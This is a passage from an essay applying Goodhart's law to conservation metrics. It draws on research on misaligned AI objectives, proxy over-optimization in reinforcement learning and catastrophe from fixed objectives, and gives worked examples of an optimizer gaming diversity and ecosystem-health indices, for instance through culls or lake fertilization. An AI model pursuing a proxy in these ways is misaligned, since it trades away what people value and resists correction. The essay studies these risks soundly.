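An index can also fail because it omits something, even when it is measured without error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better for the person, but all of them draw on the same limited resources.

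A hypothetical reserve manager has a budget of 100 to spend on wading birds, orchids, clean streams and footpaths. Raising any of these to level s costs s², so each improvement costs more than the last. The public's benefit is the sum of the four levels. Birds and orchids start at 3 each and streams and paths at 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. The manager's objective counts only birds and orchids. Moving money toward them at first raises the public's total, which peaks at 20 when all four are at 5. If the manager continues, birds and orchids end at 7.1 each and the other two at zero. The objective has risen throughout, from 6 to 14.1, but the public's total has fallen to 14.1, below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same kind of budget for a system that ranks online posts by advertising revenue and engagement but not by diversity or community well-being.

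They prove that if the optimization settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above that level, the robot could reduce it further and use the freed resources to raise its score.

The harm from omitting an attribute depends on how low that attribute can fall. A missing footpath is a nuisance, but a poisoned stream could outweigh the value of every orchid in the reserve. The loss can be arbitrarily large if changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

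The model assumes that the robot's objective always rewards more of whatever it includes, that the robot keeps optimizing until it can gain no more, and that resources are or will become scarce. Conservation often starts with easier gains, such as restoring a marsh, which can both help birds and clean the water. The theorem applies once such gains run out, but a weak optimizer may never exhaust them.

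Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first is to make the robot leave every unmentioned attribute exactly as it was, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. But then someone has to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. The second is for people to keep revising the objective, always naming the attributes that matter most at that moment. This guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes nothing, moves slowly compared with how fast people react, and doesn't interfere with the revisions. If a robot might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, people do best to switch it off immediately.

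### Stopping early

Since value often rises before it falls, an optimizer could try to stop near the peak. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues looked for this rise and fall in small artificial worlds, such as grids with a cliff along one edge, branching trees and randomly connected networks. For each world, they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true goal, and blended the two to make ten proxies of varying quality. They then optimized each proxy with increasing pressure and tracked the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward ended below an earlier peak.

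About four-fifths of the experiments therefore showed no such drop. They used randomly drawn rewards in toy worlds, so we can infer little from them about how often a carefully built ecological index would fail.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drops with geometry. They treat each possible way of behaving as a point inside a many-sided solid, with its position set by how often the program takes each action in each situation. A reward function is a direction, and behavior scores higher the farther it lies in that direction. If the proxy and the true goal point less than 90 degrees apart, the first steps improve both. Eventually the program reaches a face of the solid and can only move along it, which still raises the proxy score but may lower the true one.

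The proxy's gain per unit of movement also shrinks with every turn, and their stopping rule uses this. A planner first estimates the largest angle that could separate the proxy from the true goal. The program then stops when the gain per unit of movement drops below the sine of that angle times its maximum possible value. For an angle of 30 degrees, it stops when the gain falls below half its maximum. Until then, every goal within 30 degrees of the proxy is still improving.

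The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it reduced the reward by an average of 10% to 44%, depending on the kind of world and its size. The loss occurs because the rule stops optimization as soon as going further would set back even one possible goal. The rule may also give no protection if the planner underestimates the angle. For an index of nature, the estimate of the angle would probably have to come from experts who judge a sample of plans directly, including some unusual ones.

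### Limited capability

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine what happens when a very capable agent keeps pursuing a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, not how the agent achieves them. They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot with an untrained controller falls over, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot with a random objective rearranges the world to suit that objective, and people would want almost none of the resulting worlds. They define a catastrophe as an outcome worse than a threshold set between these two results.

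They prove that an objective must contain a great deal of information about human preferences to keep such an agent above the threshold. The amount is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the objective must cover, since any one of them may be unattainable. For an agent that maintains software, they suggest terabytes multiplied by millions or billions.

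The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This describes nature poorly, because someone who values one wet meadow will also value a similar one. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to clusters of similar outcomes, but the requirement stays enormous only if each cluster is hard to reach. It is much smaller if a planner can reach most broad types of landscape, such as forest or marsh. The enormous figures therefore probably don't apply to an index of nature, though the warning about fixed objectives may.

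The same model gives a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' law. If the agent is penalized for departing from its default behavior, and some default policies are better than others, then however tight the limit on information, some proxy within that limit does better than the default when the optimization pressure is low enough. The theorem doesn't identify this proxy or the right amount of pressure. Satisficing, which accepts a good-enough plan, and quantilizing, which picks a random plan from near the top, also limit the search. Under any of these limits, the agent also misses good plans that nobody has thought of.

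### When optimizing a proxy is harmless

Any amount of optimization is safe if the proxy ranks every possible plan in the same order as the true value. No index of nature is likely to meet this standard. Short of it, more optimization should still do good on average if nobody is gaming the score, the search stays among the kinds of plans on which people have checked it, and one of these holds for the errors:

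- Value and error are jointly normal, and the score is positively correlated with value.
- Value has a sufficiently heavier tail than the error, and the two are independent.

The optimizer must also be unable to trade away anything important that the objective omits.

The New Zealand reserve programs meet some of these conditions. They can only choose which cells to protect, so they cannot stock a bay with captive-bred fish to improve its score. But a large error in the habitat model could still lead them to protect the wrong stretch of sea.

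## Whether "biodiversity" and "ecosystem health" name one measurable thing

The mathematics of Goodhart's law compares a plan's score with its true value. If the score is a biodiversity index, there must be a fact about how much biodiversity the plan would protect, and likewise for ecosystem health. Otherwise nobody can tell when the index has gone wrong. Ecologists and philosophers have argued for decades over whether "biodiversity" or "ecosystem health" refers to a single quantity, and some think neither does.

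### All of biology

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the word "biodiversity" dates from an American scientific forum in 1986, and Walter Rosen probably coined it. By 2025 it had appeared in the titles of more than 200,000 papers.

The philosopher Sahotra Sarkar objected that the usual definition of biodiversity, variety in genes, species and ecosystems, covers all of biology, so every living thing becomes a goal of conservation and planners have no basis for choosing among them. The philosophers Joanna Burch-Brown and Alfred Archer defended the concept in 2017, replying that variety consists of differences between things, so people can protect it without protecting every organism. They are right that, by almost any measure, saving a forest in Madagascar preserves more variety than saving an equal area of Ohio. But most planners face closer choices, such as between one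 rainforest with more kinds of beetle and another with more kinds of frog.

Conservation scientists call a measure that represents biodiversity itself, such as the number of species, a true surrogate. Nobody can observe every species in a region, so planners estimate the true surrogate from an estimator surrogate, such as soil, rainfall or vegetation. A soil map is therefore used to estimate something that is itself only a surrogate for biodiversity. An optimizer given only the map might rank an old quarry with six types of soil above an ancient wood with one.

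### Species and several other things

James Maclaurin and Kim Sterelny tried in 2008 to build the concept of biodiversity from units that exist in nature whether or not anyone measures them. They chose species, understood as lineages that evolve separately. On this view, a list of a region's species is also a rough catalog of its different forms of life and of the material available for future evolution.

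Maclaurin and Sterelny accepted that a count of species misses a good deal, since it is the same for three species of maple as for a maple, a pine and a frog. They therefore considered adding other dimensions, including bodily form, evolutionary history and interactions among species. Form can be mapped in a morphospace, an imaginary space where each axis is a trait and each organism is a point. The best-known example, which David Raup published in 1966, describes coiled shells by traits such as how fast the coil widens. It works because the shells share a basic plan. No such set of axes fits both shells and orchids, so Maclaurin and Sterelny expected each morphospace to cover only one group of related organisms.

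This account is probably closer to how ecologists think than any single index, but it provides no exchange rate for deciding, for example, how many new beetle species would make up for losing half the range of shell shapes. Burch-Brown and Archer also thought it leaned too heavily on species. If some plants of a species flower early and others late, the species has a better chance of flowering when its pollinators are active as the climate warms. An optimizer that counted species could discard all the late-flowering plants without lowering its score.

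### Whatever the procedure optimizes

Sarkar's solution was to start from what planners do. They divide a region into cells, list their surrogates and set a target for each, such as five populations of every orchid. A computer then finds either the smallest set of cells that meets all the targets or the set of a fixed size that meets as many targets as possible. Sarkar defined biodiversity as "what is being optimized by the place prioritization procedures" when they rank places using true surrogates.

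Defining biodiversity as whatever a planning procedure optimizes makes it measurable by construction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that this definition also rules out mistakes. A thermometer can be faulty because temperature is not defined as whatever thermometers measure, but under this definition the procedure can't be optimizing the wrong thing. Goodhart's law could then never apply to biodiversity, since the plan with the highest score would have the most of it by definition, even if the result looked lifeless to an ecologist. Two procedures with different targets would also define two different things, so planners who used them could not disagree about which reserve had more biodiversity.

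The objection goes slightly too far, because Sarkar's definition mentions true surrogates and so still allows one kind of error. If a planner estimates species from a misleading soil map, the plan fails by Sarkar's standard. But the definition doesn't count flaws in the choice of species as the true surrogate, or in the choice of targets, as errors, and a strong optimizer would exploit those flaws.

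Defenders can fairly judge a definition of this kind by its usefulness when a committee applies it, because the members can look at the finished map and reject it for reasons unrelated to the definition. A program with no other goal has no other basis for rejecting the map. Burch-Brown and Archer noticed a related problem in an earlier version of the definition, in which Sarkar equated biodiversity with whatever conservation biologists conserve. On that version, the need to protect biodiversity can't explain why anyone should do conservation.

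### The case for dropping the concept

Carlos Santana thinks that conservation science would do better without biodiversity, or with a much smaller role for it. Santana (2013), in *Save the planet*, calls the concept an "unnecessary placeholder" for everything people value in living nature, which he calls biological value. His argument, including the parts he developed in later papers, comes to this:

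1. Conservationists aim at biodiversity because protecting it is supposed to protect biological value.
2. The different kinds of diversity correlate only loosely with one another.
3. They also correlate only loosely with biological value.
4. So conservationists should work out what they value and measure that directly.

To support the second premise, Santana can cite the Cape region of South Africa, where one study found more species in the west but more evolutionary diversity in the east. The third premise rests on familiar judgments: many people would rather save the grey wolf than a species of minnow, they value old forests whatever species they contain, and few would regret the extinction of the Ebola virus.

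Burch-Brown and Archer reject the first premise. They think variety is one of several good things about nature, and compare it to self-respect, which is worth having even though it isn't the whole of a good life. This seems right, and it lets them accept the third premise without giving up the concept.

They argue against the second that a general concept can be useful even if its parts vary independently, because different kinds of diversity may have similar effects. They cite a 2012 review by 17 ecologists, which reported that the total mass of living things tends to be steadier in communities with more genetic, species or functional diversity. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the truth of the long-debated link between diversity and stability as elusive. Even if the ecologists are right, a shared effect gives scientists a reason to study diversity in general but doesn't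 turn its parts into one number. Where the parts correlate loosely, an optimizer can raise one while another falls.

Santana also argued that if diversity were good in itself, people should want as much of it as possible, even if that meant engineering new species. Burch-Brown and Archer answered that people value friendship without trying to have as many friends as possible. They think people should protect variety in balance with other goods rather than maximize it. Their answer works, but it means the concept's defenders agree with its leading critic that nobody should tell a powerful optimizer to produce as much biodiversity as it can.

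Santana's alternative leaves biological value undefined and relies on economics and political science to help settle conflicts over it. That could work well when people want something specific, such as wolves in a particular valley. But when they want different things, removing the word "biodiversity" only makes the disagreement more visible, though that may still be an improvement.

### A concept that people will go on contesting

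Newman and Peres-Neto, in *From metrics to meaning*, explain the long argument differently. They think diversity is an essentially contested concept, a term the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced in the 1950s. Fairness and democracy are standard examples. People who use such a concept approve of what it describes, but it has several parts, and reasonable people weight the parts differently. Because the disagreement is partly about values, more data won't end it.

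They imagine a biologist who has to choose which of two sites to open to development. In a version with invented numbers, Pond A has ten species, but one makes up 82% of the animals and the other nine make up 2% each. Pond B has five equally common species. On a plain species count, A scores 10 and B scores 5. Other formulas give less weight to rare species and express the result as an effective number, meaning the number of equally common species that would be just as diverse. A scores 2.4 when rare species get moderately less weight and 1.5 when they get even less, while B still scores 5 in both cases.

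Newman and Peres-Neto argue that how much to discount rare species is not a scientific question, since it depends on which species people think matter. They separate such choices from technical requirements, such as the requirement that combining two equally diverse communities with no species in common should double the diversity. This requirement rules out some formulas without settling how much rare species should count, so some measures of diversity are better than others even though people disagree about the concept.

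An optimizer can exploit the discount. Suppose a wood holds 1,000 birds, of which 800 belong to one species and 50 to each of four others. With the stronger discount, its effective number of species is 1.5. Killing 750 birds of the most common species raises this number to 5, because all five species are then equally common, even though the wood has lost three-quarters of its birds.

The first target of the Kunming-Montreal framework concerns areas "of high biodiversity importance". Newman and Peres-Neto point out that the framework has no single definition of such areas and lets each country choose its own. That makes sense if the concept is contested, but it also lets a government choose a definition that excludes the land it wants to develop.

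Their main advice is to report several measures and to be open about the values behind each. This helps a planner because if one plan scores higher than another no matter how heavily rare species are discounted, nobody has to agree on the right discount. The two ponds are a harder case because their ranking depends on the discount, so someone has to choose one.

### Health as a product of three numbers

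Ecosystem health promises something that biodiversity lacks, a single judgment about how well the whole system is working. The ecological economist Robert Costanza proposed a formula for it in 1992. Costanza (2012), in *Ecosystem health and ecological engineering*, writes it as

H = V × O × R

V is vigor, the system's activity, often measured as the rate at which plants and algae produce new organic matter. O is organization, which covers the diversity of species and the connections among them. R is resilience, the ability to keep the same structure under stress. O and R run from 0 to 1, while V has no upper limit.

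*What is a healthy ecosystem?* (Costanza and Mageau, 1999) explains how to measure an ecosystem's vigor, organization and resilience. Ecologists measure organization by tracing the flow of food and energy between species. A community of specialists that each eat one or two kinds of prey scores higher on organization than one with the same number of generalists. Resilience depends on the largest stress a system can absorb and how quickly it recovers. Multiplying the three is attractive because a system that completely lacks one of them scores zero. For example, rocks have no vigor, and intensively managed plantations have almost no resilience.

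A fertilized lake is the obvious test. Nutrients wash in from farms and the algae multiply. Bacteria then feed on the dead algae and use up the oxygen, and fish die. Ecologists call this eutrophication. Productivity soars, so V rises steeply. Costanza still regards such a lake as unhealthy, because the gain in metabolism is usually more than outweighed by the loss of organization and resilience. The word "usually" matters here, as some invented numbers show:

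| Lake | V | O | R | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lake | 100 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 64 |
| Fertilized, with the losses Costanza expects | 400 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 48 |
| Fertilized, with a smaller loss of organization | 400 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 80 |
| Fertilized, with a murky state that is hard to reverse | 400 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 96 |

The second row shows the result Costanza wants. In the third, the food web is damaged slightly less, and the polluted lake scores above the clear one. The formula allows this because a fourfold rise in productivity outweighs any loss that leaves more than a quarter of the original O × R.

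The last row depends on which condition of the ecosystem R refers to, and someone has to decide which condition is worth keeping before anyone can calculate R. For example, a murky lake full of algae can be very stable and may stay murky for years after farmers cut back on fertilizer. The lake has high resilience if ecologists measure its ability to stay as it is now, but almost none if they measure its ability to stay clear.

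V has no ceiling, which is a bigger problem for an optimizer than for an observer. Raising both O and R to a perfect 1 would lift the clear lake's score only from 64 to 100. Any further gain has to come from productivity. A program maximizing H would therefore favor the most fertilized lake that still kept a tolerable food web.

Costanza and Mageau also offer a test that doesn't use the product. A system is healthy if it lasts for its natural life span, and pollution is unhealthy because it ends the lake's clear state too soon. All three fertilized lakes fail this test, so the two accounts of health can disagree. The life-span test gives the better result, but it is hard to use as an objective because it requires an estimate of how long the clear state would otherwise have lasted. Costanza remarks that people can only know afterwards whether a system was sustainable.

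Costanza and Mageau meant their method for comparing similar ecosystems or following one ecosystem over time. An optimizer with control over land could instead replace one ecosystem with another. For example, it might heavily fertilize a peat bog to turn it into a reed swamp, because reed swamps grow faster. Costanza counts naturally nutrient-rich lakes as healthier, and he wants engineers to design healthy ecosystems, including new combinations of species. That is a defensible goal for damaged land, but a designed ecosystem could score highly with no natural history.

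### Whether an ecosystem can be ill

The ecologist Glenn Suter objected in 1993 that ecosystems are not organisms and so cannot have properties of organisms such as health. Costanza agrees that ecosystems aren't organisms, but replies that both are complex living systems and that his definition of health doesn't rely on the analogy. This answers Suter's objection as stated, but it also makes the word "health" less persuasive, since people care about health largely because of what illness does to someone.

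Jamieson (1995), in *Ecosystem Health*, develops that point. A friend who is ill may dislike her condition, whatever anyone else thinks of it, but a lake has no point of view, as Newman also observed, so talk of its health can only reflect the preferences of the people discussing it. Jamieson considers the objection that people call plants diseased, although plants have no point of view either. He answers that a plant is at least a single thing, and that people respond quite differently to a neglected houseplant and a neglected dog.

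Jamieson adds that even human health is less objective than it seems, since German doctors treat low blood pressure that Americans regard as a sign of health. Preferences about landscapes are even less stable, and people from green, rainy places often see the deserts of the American West as dead. Costanza's formula is similarly biased against deserts, because even an intact desert produces little plant matter. Jamieson also worries that medical language would lead people to leave environmental disputes to "ecodocs", when the real problem is how people live.

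Costanza accepts that ecosystem health is a normative concept and considers this an advantage, because environmental decisions always rest on some goal. His view on this point is closer to Jamieson's than it seems. If people have to supply the goal, they should state it before anyone builds the index.

A more ambitious defense comes from Nelson (1995), in *Health and Disease as ‘Thick’ Concepts in Ecosystemic Contexts*. A thick concept, such as courage or brutality, describes something and evaluates it at the same time. Nelson thinks illness is one too. If a man giggles whenever he hears that a colleague is sick, either he has a bad character or he doesn't understand the word. Nelson uses two cases to show that the concept needs both elements:

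- Some salmon waste away and die after spawning, as evolution has shaped them to do, but nobody would call a dying salmon healthy. Normal biological function is therefore not enough.
- Nineteenth-century doctors treated a slave's wish to escape as a disease called drapetomania. If illness were only what a society disapproves of, they would have been right.

Nelson admits that calling an ecosystem sick doesn't by itself create a moral duty to it, since people also speak of a sick carburetor and no one has a moral duty to a carburetor. Calling a bay ill has moral force only if the bay has a value that human preferences don't explain. If a society's goals determined what counted as health, a society that cared only about global warming could call the polluted Chesapeake Bay healthy, because the bay stores more carbon as it becomes more eutrophic. An optimizer with a carbon target would have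 the same reason to leave the pollution alone.

Nelson's argument that nature does have such value starts from experience. A traveler overwhelmed by a sight of mountains believes he is responding to their beauty, and would lose his motivation if he came to believe that he had projected it onto them. This may accurately describe how people feel, but it doesn't show that they are right, and Nelson claims only to have shown that his view is possible.

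Callicott once held a similar position, that health is both a condition scientists can describe and a good in itself. Nelson reports that Callicott later returned to separating facts from values. In his later account, health is the normal occurrence of ecological processes, which is an objective matter, and people give it value. This more modest version is easier to use because a planner can check whether a lake still recycles its nutrients without first settling why that matters, although the planner still needs a standard for what counts as "normal".

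Some philosophers of biology have recently tried to answer Suter more directly with what they call the organizational approach. In a body, the heart and stomach keep each other working. Ecosystems have similar loops, in which plants feed animals, dead plants and animals feed fungi and bacteria, and these release nutrients for plants. On this view, an ecosystem is healthy if its parts keep the whole going, or if it can compensate when one of them fails. A European bumblebee that pollinates at least 53 native plant species in New Zealand leaves the ecosystems there healthy, but it can make an ecosystem elsewhere ill by displacing local pollinators. The fertilized lake is ill because the loop between algae and fish has broken.

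This approach makes ecosystem illness more than a metaphor, but it has trouble identifying the whole that has to keep going. Settlers brought goats and rats to the Caribbean island of Redonda in the late 1500s, and the animals stripped it of nearly all its trees. Supporters of the approach call the ruined island unhealthy, yet goats and rats were still living there when a restoration program began in 2017, so the ecosystem had kept going in some form for about four centuries. To explain why that doesn't count, supporters point to the island's loss of biodiversity, so their definition of health depends on biodiversity, the other disputed concept. The approach also doesn't answer Jamieson, since a loop can break without anyone minding.

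### Writing an objective for one lake

Suppose an agency wants a program to manage a lake and asks people on each side of these disputes to write the program's objective. Maclaurin and Sterelny would begin with the number of species and add separate scores for bodily form, evolutionary history and interactions. The agency would have to supply weights, or a minimum for each score, because their theory includes neither.

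Sarkar would provide a list of surrogates with targets, and the program could report exactly which targets a plan met. The agency would then need ecologists with the power to reject a plan that met every target, and they would have to judge it by a standard other than Sarkar's definition.

Santana would ask local people what they value about the lake, and they might name otters, safe drinking water and somewhere to swim. An objective based on that list is easier to check than one about biodiversity, but a strong optimizer could sacrifice whatever people forgot to mention, such as the dragonflies.

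Burch-Brown and Archer would include variety but refuse to maximize it. Their view requires either a threshold for enough variety or a person who weighs variety against other goods in each decision. Newman and Peres-Neto would want the agency to explain its discount for rare species. The agency should also fix the discount before it sees any plans, so that nobody can choose the formula to favor a particular plan.

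Costanza's formula would have to change before the program could use it safely. Vigor should count in the lake's favor only within the usual range for that kind of lake, so that a sudden fourfold rise in algae lowers the score. The agency would also have to define resilience as the ability to stay clear. Jamieson would ask the agency to record who wanted a clear lake and why.

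## Species richness, phylogenetic diversity and functional diversity

An agency that wanted variety in its lake would probably start by counting the species. This count, called species richness, is the most common measure of diversity in both the popular media and the ecological literature, as Tom Leinster notes in *Entropy and Diversity* (2020). It ignores how common each species is and how much the species differ. Ecologists have developed other measures to correct each fault, but an optimizer can exploit those too.

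### How common each species is

Shannon entropy, which ecologists borrowed from information theory, measures how hard it is to guess the species of an organism picked at random. If pᵢ is the share of organisms that belong to species i, the formula is

H′ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a community of 300 members of one species and 700 of another to a community of 500 of each. The uneven community has an entropy of 0.61, while the even one has 0.69, the highest value possible with two species.

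An entropy of 0.61 means little to most people, so ecologists raise the constant e to that power. The result is an effective number of species, in this case 1.84 equally common ones. It belongs to a family of measures known as Hill numbers:

D(q) = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The order q sets how much rare species count. At q = 0 the formula gives species richness. It has no value at q = 1 itself, but as q approaches 1 it approaches the exponential of Shannon entropy. At q = 2 it becomes 1/Σpᵢ², which gives rare species even less weight. Here is how the three orders score the uneven community and some changes to it:

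| Community | q = 0 (richness) | q = 1 | q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 and 700 | 2 | 1.84 | 1.72 |
| 300 and 300, after a cull of 400 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 300, 700 and one stranger of a third species | 3 | 1.86 | 1.73 |
| One animal of each of the first two species | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A manager scored on richness does best by introducing the new species. A manager scored on either of the other orders does much better by shooting 400 animals, and can then shoot another 598 without lowering the score, because Hill numbers depend only on the species' proportions. A cull can be good ecology, as when deer have overrun a wood, but it raises the score just as much when the more common species is a native seabird in its own breeding colony.

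*An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) points out that maximizing a Hill number of a given order also maximizes the corresponding entropy, so an optimizer would choose the same plan with either measure. For any fixed list of species, Hill numbers of every order above zero are highest when all the species are equally common. Natural communities are almost never that even. In a meadow with as many hawks as voles, for example, the hawks would starve unless people fed them.

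*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) lists axioms that ecologists have proposed for any measure of diversity. For example, merging two identical species into one should leave the score unchanged, and the score should fall if species become more alike. Leinster proved that only the Hill numbers satisfy these axioms if every species is treated as completely unlike every other. This is a strong reason to prefer Hill numbers to other formulas based on abundance, but real species don't meet this condition, since two ladybird species differ much less than a ladybird and a whale.

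### Local gains and global losses

Whether richness rises or falls can also depend on the size of the area measured. Suppose ten islands each have 20 bird species found nowhere else, and settlers bring the same five mainland species to every island. The newcomers drive three native species to extinction on each island. Every island now has 22 species instead of 20, so each island's manager can report a gain, but the total number of species, including the five from the mainland, has fallen from 205 to 175.

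A planner scored on the global number of species would have kept the settlers' birds out. But people can also increase that number. In Nautilus' *Is the modern mass extinction overrated*, the biologist Chris Thomas gives the example of the Italian sparrow. House sparrows spread out of Asia with farming and met Spanish sparrows around the Mediterranean, probably about 6,000 years ago. Their hybrid offspring became a separate species, which can breed with either parent species but mostly doesn't. Thomas thinks it entirely possible that humans will increase the number of species on land in the long run.

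He may be right, but the timescale is too long to help anyone alive now. The example also shows how little a species count measures, since one new sparrow species would offset the loss of the last rhinoceros species.

### A tree and a range of traits

In 1992, the biologist Daniel Faith proposed measuring the differences between species by their phylogenetic diversity (PD), the total length of the branches that connect them on the evolutionary tree. Branch length can mean the number of inherited characters that changed along the branch, as in Faith's illustration, where the branches connecting four species total 28 changes. More often it means time. Conservation planners usually include the branches back to the root of the tree, so that a single species also has a score.

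A simplified tree contains three beetles and a tuatara, a lizard-like reptile from New Zealand with no close living relatives. The beetles share a stem of length 9 and then split into branches of length 1 each. The tuatara has its own branch of length 10. Two beetles have a phylogenetic diversity of 9 + 1 + 1 = 11, while a beetle and the tuatara have 9 + 1 + 10 = 20. The whole tree has 22, so saving one beetle and the tuatara keeps 91% of the evolutionary history with half of the species.

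Functional diversity (FD) measures differences in how organisms live. One common version, functional richness, places each species in a space whose axes are traits, such as size or diet. It then takes the volume of the smallest shape without dents that encloses them all, the convex hull. With a single trait this is just the range from the lowest value to the highest. Let the trait be the percentage of plants in the diet, with invented values of 0 for a hunting beetle, 50 for a mixed feeder, 100 for a leaf-eater and 10 for the tuatara. A planner who can save only two species then has six choices:

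| Pair saved | Richness | PD | FD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting beetle and leaf-eater | 2 | 11 | 100 |
| Hunting beetle and mixed feeder | 2 | 11 | 50 |
| Mixed feeder and leaf-eater | 2 | 11 | 50 |
| Leaf-eater and tuatara | 2 | 20 | 90 |
| Mixed feeder and tuatara | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Hunting beetle and tuatara | 2 | 20 | 10 |

Species richness is the same for every option. Maximizing phylogenetic diversity means keeping the tuatara and either beetle, while maximizing functional diversity means keeping the hunter and the leaf-eater and losing the tuatara. If the trait were body weight, maximizing functional diversity would also mean keeping the tuatara, because it weighs far more than any beetle. Whoever picks the traits therefore has considerable control over which species survive.

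Trait data are also scarce, so ecologists often fill the gaps with statistical estimates. *Native diversity buffers against severity of non-native tree invasions* warns that these estimates are more uncertain and may leave out rare species that have unusual ecological roles. An evolutionary tree is usually easier to get, which is a large part of PD's appeal.

### Deciding which species to rescue

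Real planners also have to consider money and the odds of success. The economist Martin Weitzman put the problem in terms of Noah's Ark in 1998. Noah has too little room for every species, so he ranks them by

R = (D + U) × ΔP / C

Each species is scored as (D + U) × ΔP / C, where D is how distinct the species is, U is its direct value to people, ΔP is how much protection improves its chance of survival, and C is the cost of protecting it. Suppose the tuatara has a D of 10, a beetle species has a D of 1, and both have a U of 2. If protecting the tuatara costs 4 and raises its chance of survival by 0.2, it scores 12 × 0.2 / 4 = 0.6. If protecting the beetle costs 1 and raises its chance of survival by 0.5, it scores 3 × 0.5 / 1 = 1.5, so the beetle has priority.

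The formula corrects the mistake of spending everything on the most remarkable species even when the money would do little for it. But it needs D and U in the same unit, and nobody has a convincing way to convert between millions of years and, say, the pleasure of seeing a panda. A species' D also changes when its relatives die out. If two of the three beetles go extinct, the last one becomes the only species carrying the shared stem, and its D rises from 1 to 10. Weitzman found that the best solution fully protects some species and gives the rest no protection, except for at most one that is partly protected. A program following the formula would therefore give nothing to some species that a minister would probably give a little money to.

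The best-known conservation scheme based on evolutionary history is the EDGE of Existence programme, run by the Zoological Society of London. EDGE stands for "evolutionarily distinct and globally endangered". Its original method divides the length of each branch equally among the species that descend from it. The tuatara gets its full 10, and each beetle gets 1 + 9/3 = 4. These shares, called ED, add up to the 22 of the whole tree. The score is

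EDGE = ln(1 + ED) + GE × ln 2

GE runs from 0 for a species of least concern on the Red List to 4 for a critically endangered one. Each step toward extinction raises the score as much as doubling 1 + ED. A critically endangered beetle scores 4.4, and a tuatara listed as vulnerable, a lower category, would score 3.8, so the beetle ranks first here too.

A species' EDGE score rises with its evolutionary distinctiveness and its risk of extinction, so the total would be a bad objective to maximize. A program could raise it by pushing distinctive species closer to extinction. The score's designers intended it to set priorities and draw attention to unusual animals that few people have heard of, and it works well for that purpose.

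The list also has to be global. *Global conservation of phylogenetic diversity captures more than just functional diversity* (Owen, Gumbs and colleagues, 2019) considers 94 threatened species of *Acropora* coral in 141 reef regions, and examines what happens if each region protects the species that would add most to its own PD. Seventy-two of the species would make at least one region's list even if each region could protect fewer than ten. The other 22 would make a list only if regions could protect more, and *Acropora plumosa* would make none until every region could protect 57. Every region could therefore score well on its own PD while a species went extinct globally.

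### Whether PD captures FD

In *Prioritizing phylogenetic diversity captures functional diversity unreliably*, Mazel, Pennell and colleagues (2018) write that they know of no clear direct benefit from branch length itself. People want phylogenetic diversity because they expect distant relatives to differ in form and function. Mazel and colleagues call this bet the phylogenetic gambit, and they tested it on 4,616 species of mammals, 9,993 of birds and 1,536 of tropical fish. They used four traits for mammals and birds (diet, body mass, time of day when active, and feeding height) and six for fish.

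They divided the animals into pools, each consisting either of one family or of the species in one large square of the map. From each pool they picked a tenth of the species, then two-tenths and so on, in three ways: at random, to maximize PD, and to maximize FD directly. They repeated the random choice and the PD choice 1,000 times each and calculated

surrogacy = (FD from PD choice − FD from random choice) / (best FD − FD from random choice)

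In the example of the beetles and the tuatara, the average FD of all six pairs is 56.7 and the highest is 100. The three pairs with the highest PD have an average FD of only 46.7. Surrogacy is therefore −10/43.3, or −23%, which means the planner would have done better on average by choosing a pair at random.

Results were better for real animals. Surrogacy averaged 18% and was positive in 88% of the pools, though it ranged from −85% to 92%. Mazel and colleagues describe the average as 18% more FD than random choice, but by their formula it is 18% of the gap in FD between random choice and the best possible choice. When they compared single sets within a pool, the set chosen for PD had more FD than the random set only 64% of the time.

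Maximizing phylogenetic diversity (PD) can fail to preserve functional diversity. In the Sahara, the cheetah shares its range with a much smaller cat, a close relative. A program maximizing PD tends to keep only one of the two, and if it keeps the small cat, the region loses its large predator. In New Guinea, many bat species diverged long ago but still live in much the same way, so the program keeps them all and gains little functional diversity. A planner can't easily spot such cases by checking whether related species tend to share traits, because that tendency correlated only weakly with how well PD stood in for functional diversity (0.17 on average).

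Mazel and colleagues measured how maximizing PD affects FD, so these results are more useful for judging an objective than an ordinary correlation would be. On this evidence, PD is a weak but usually helpful proxy for a handful of traits.

Owen and colleagues, who include Faith and staff of the EDGE programme, replied that a handful of traits was the wrong thing to test, because PD is supposed to capture features of every kind, including ones nobody has thought to look for. A table of diets and body weights would miss, for example, a substance in the venom of a funnel-web spider that may treat brain damage after strokes, and another in Tasmanian devil milk that fights resistant bacteria.

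The objection is fair, but it makes PD's main benefit very hard to check. In their 2019 reply to Owen and colleagues, Mazel and colleagues agreed that other traits might behave differently. They asked for tests against benefits to people, since two striking anecdotes can't show that choosing species by PD captures such benefits more often than chance. They also answered the complaint that local priorities can mislead by pointing to their worldwide analysis of families, which gave a surrogacy of 15%, not far from the 21% they found for map squares.

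### PD and useful plants

Botanists soon supplied a test of the kind Mazel and colleagues wanted. Molina-Venegas, Rodríguez and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum levels of global phylogenetic diversity efficiently capture plant services for humankind*, went through an encyclopedia of the world's plants and recorded how people use each of 13,489 genera, the groups of related species one level above the species. They found 9,478 uses in 28 categories, such as food, timber and medicine. Choosing genera to maximize PD captured more uses than choosing at random, whatever the number of genera chosen. The gain ranged from 4% to 46%, and PD did better in 92% of the comparisons for single categories. (These are plain percentage gains over random choice, so they can't be set beside the 18% for animals.)

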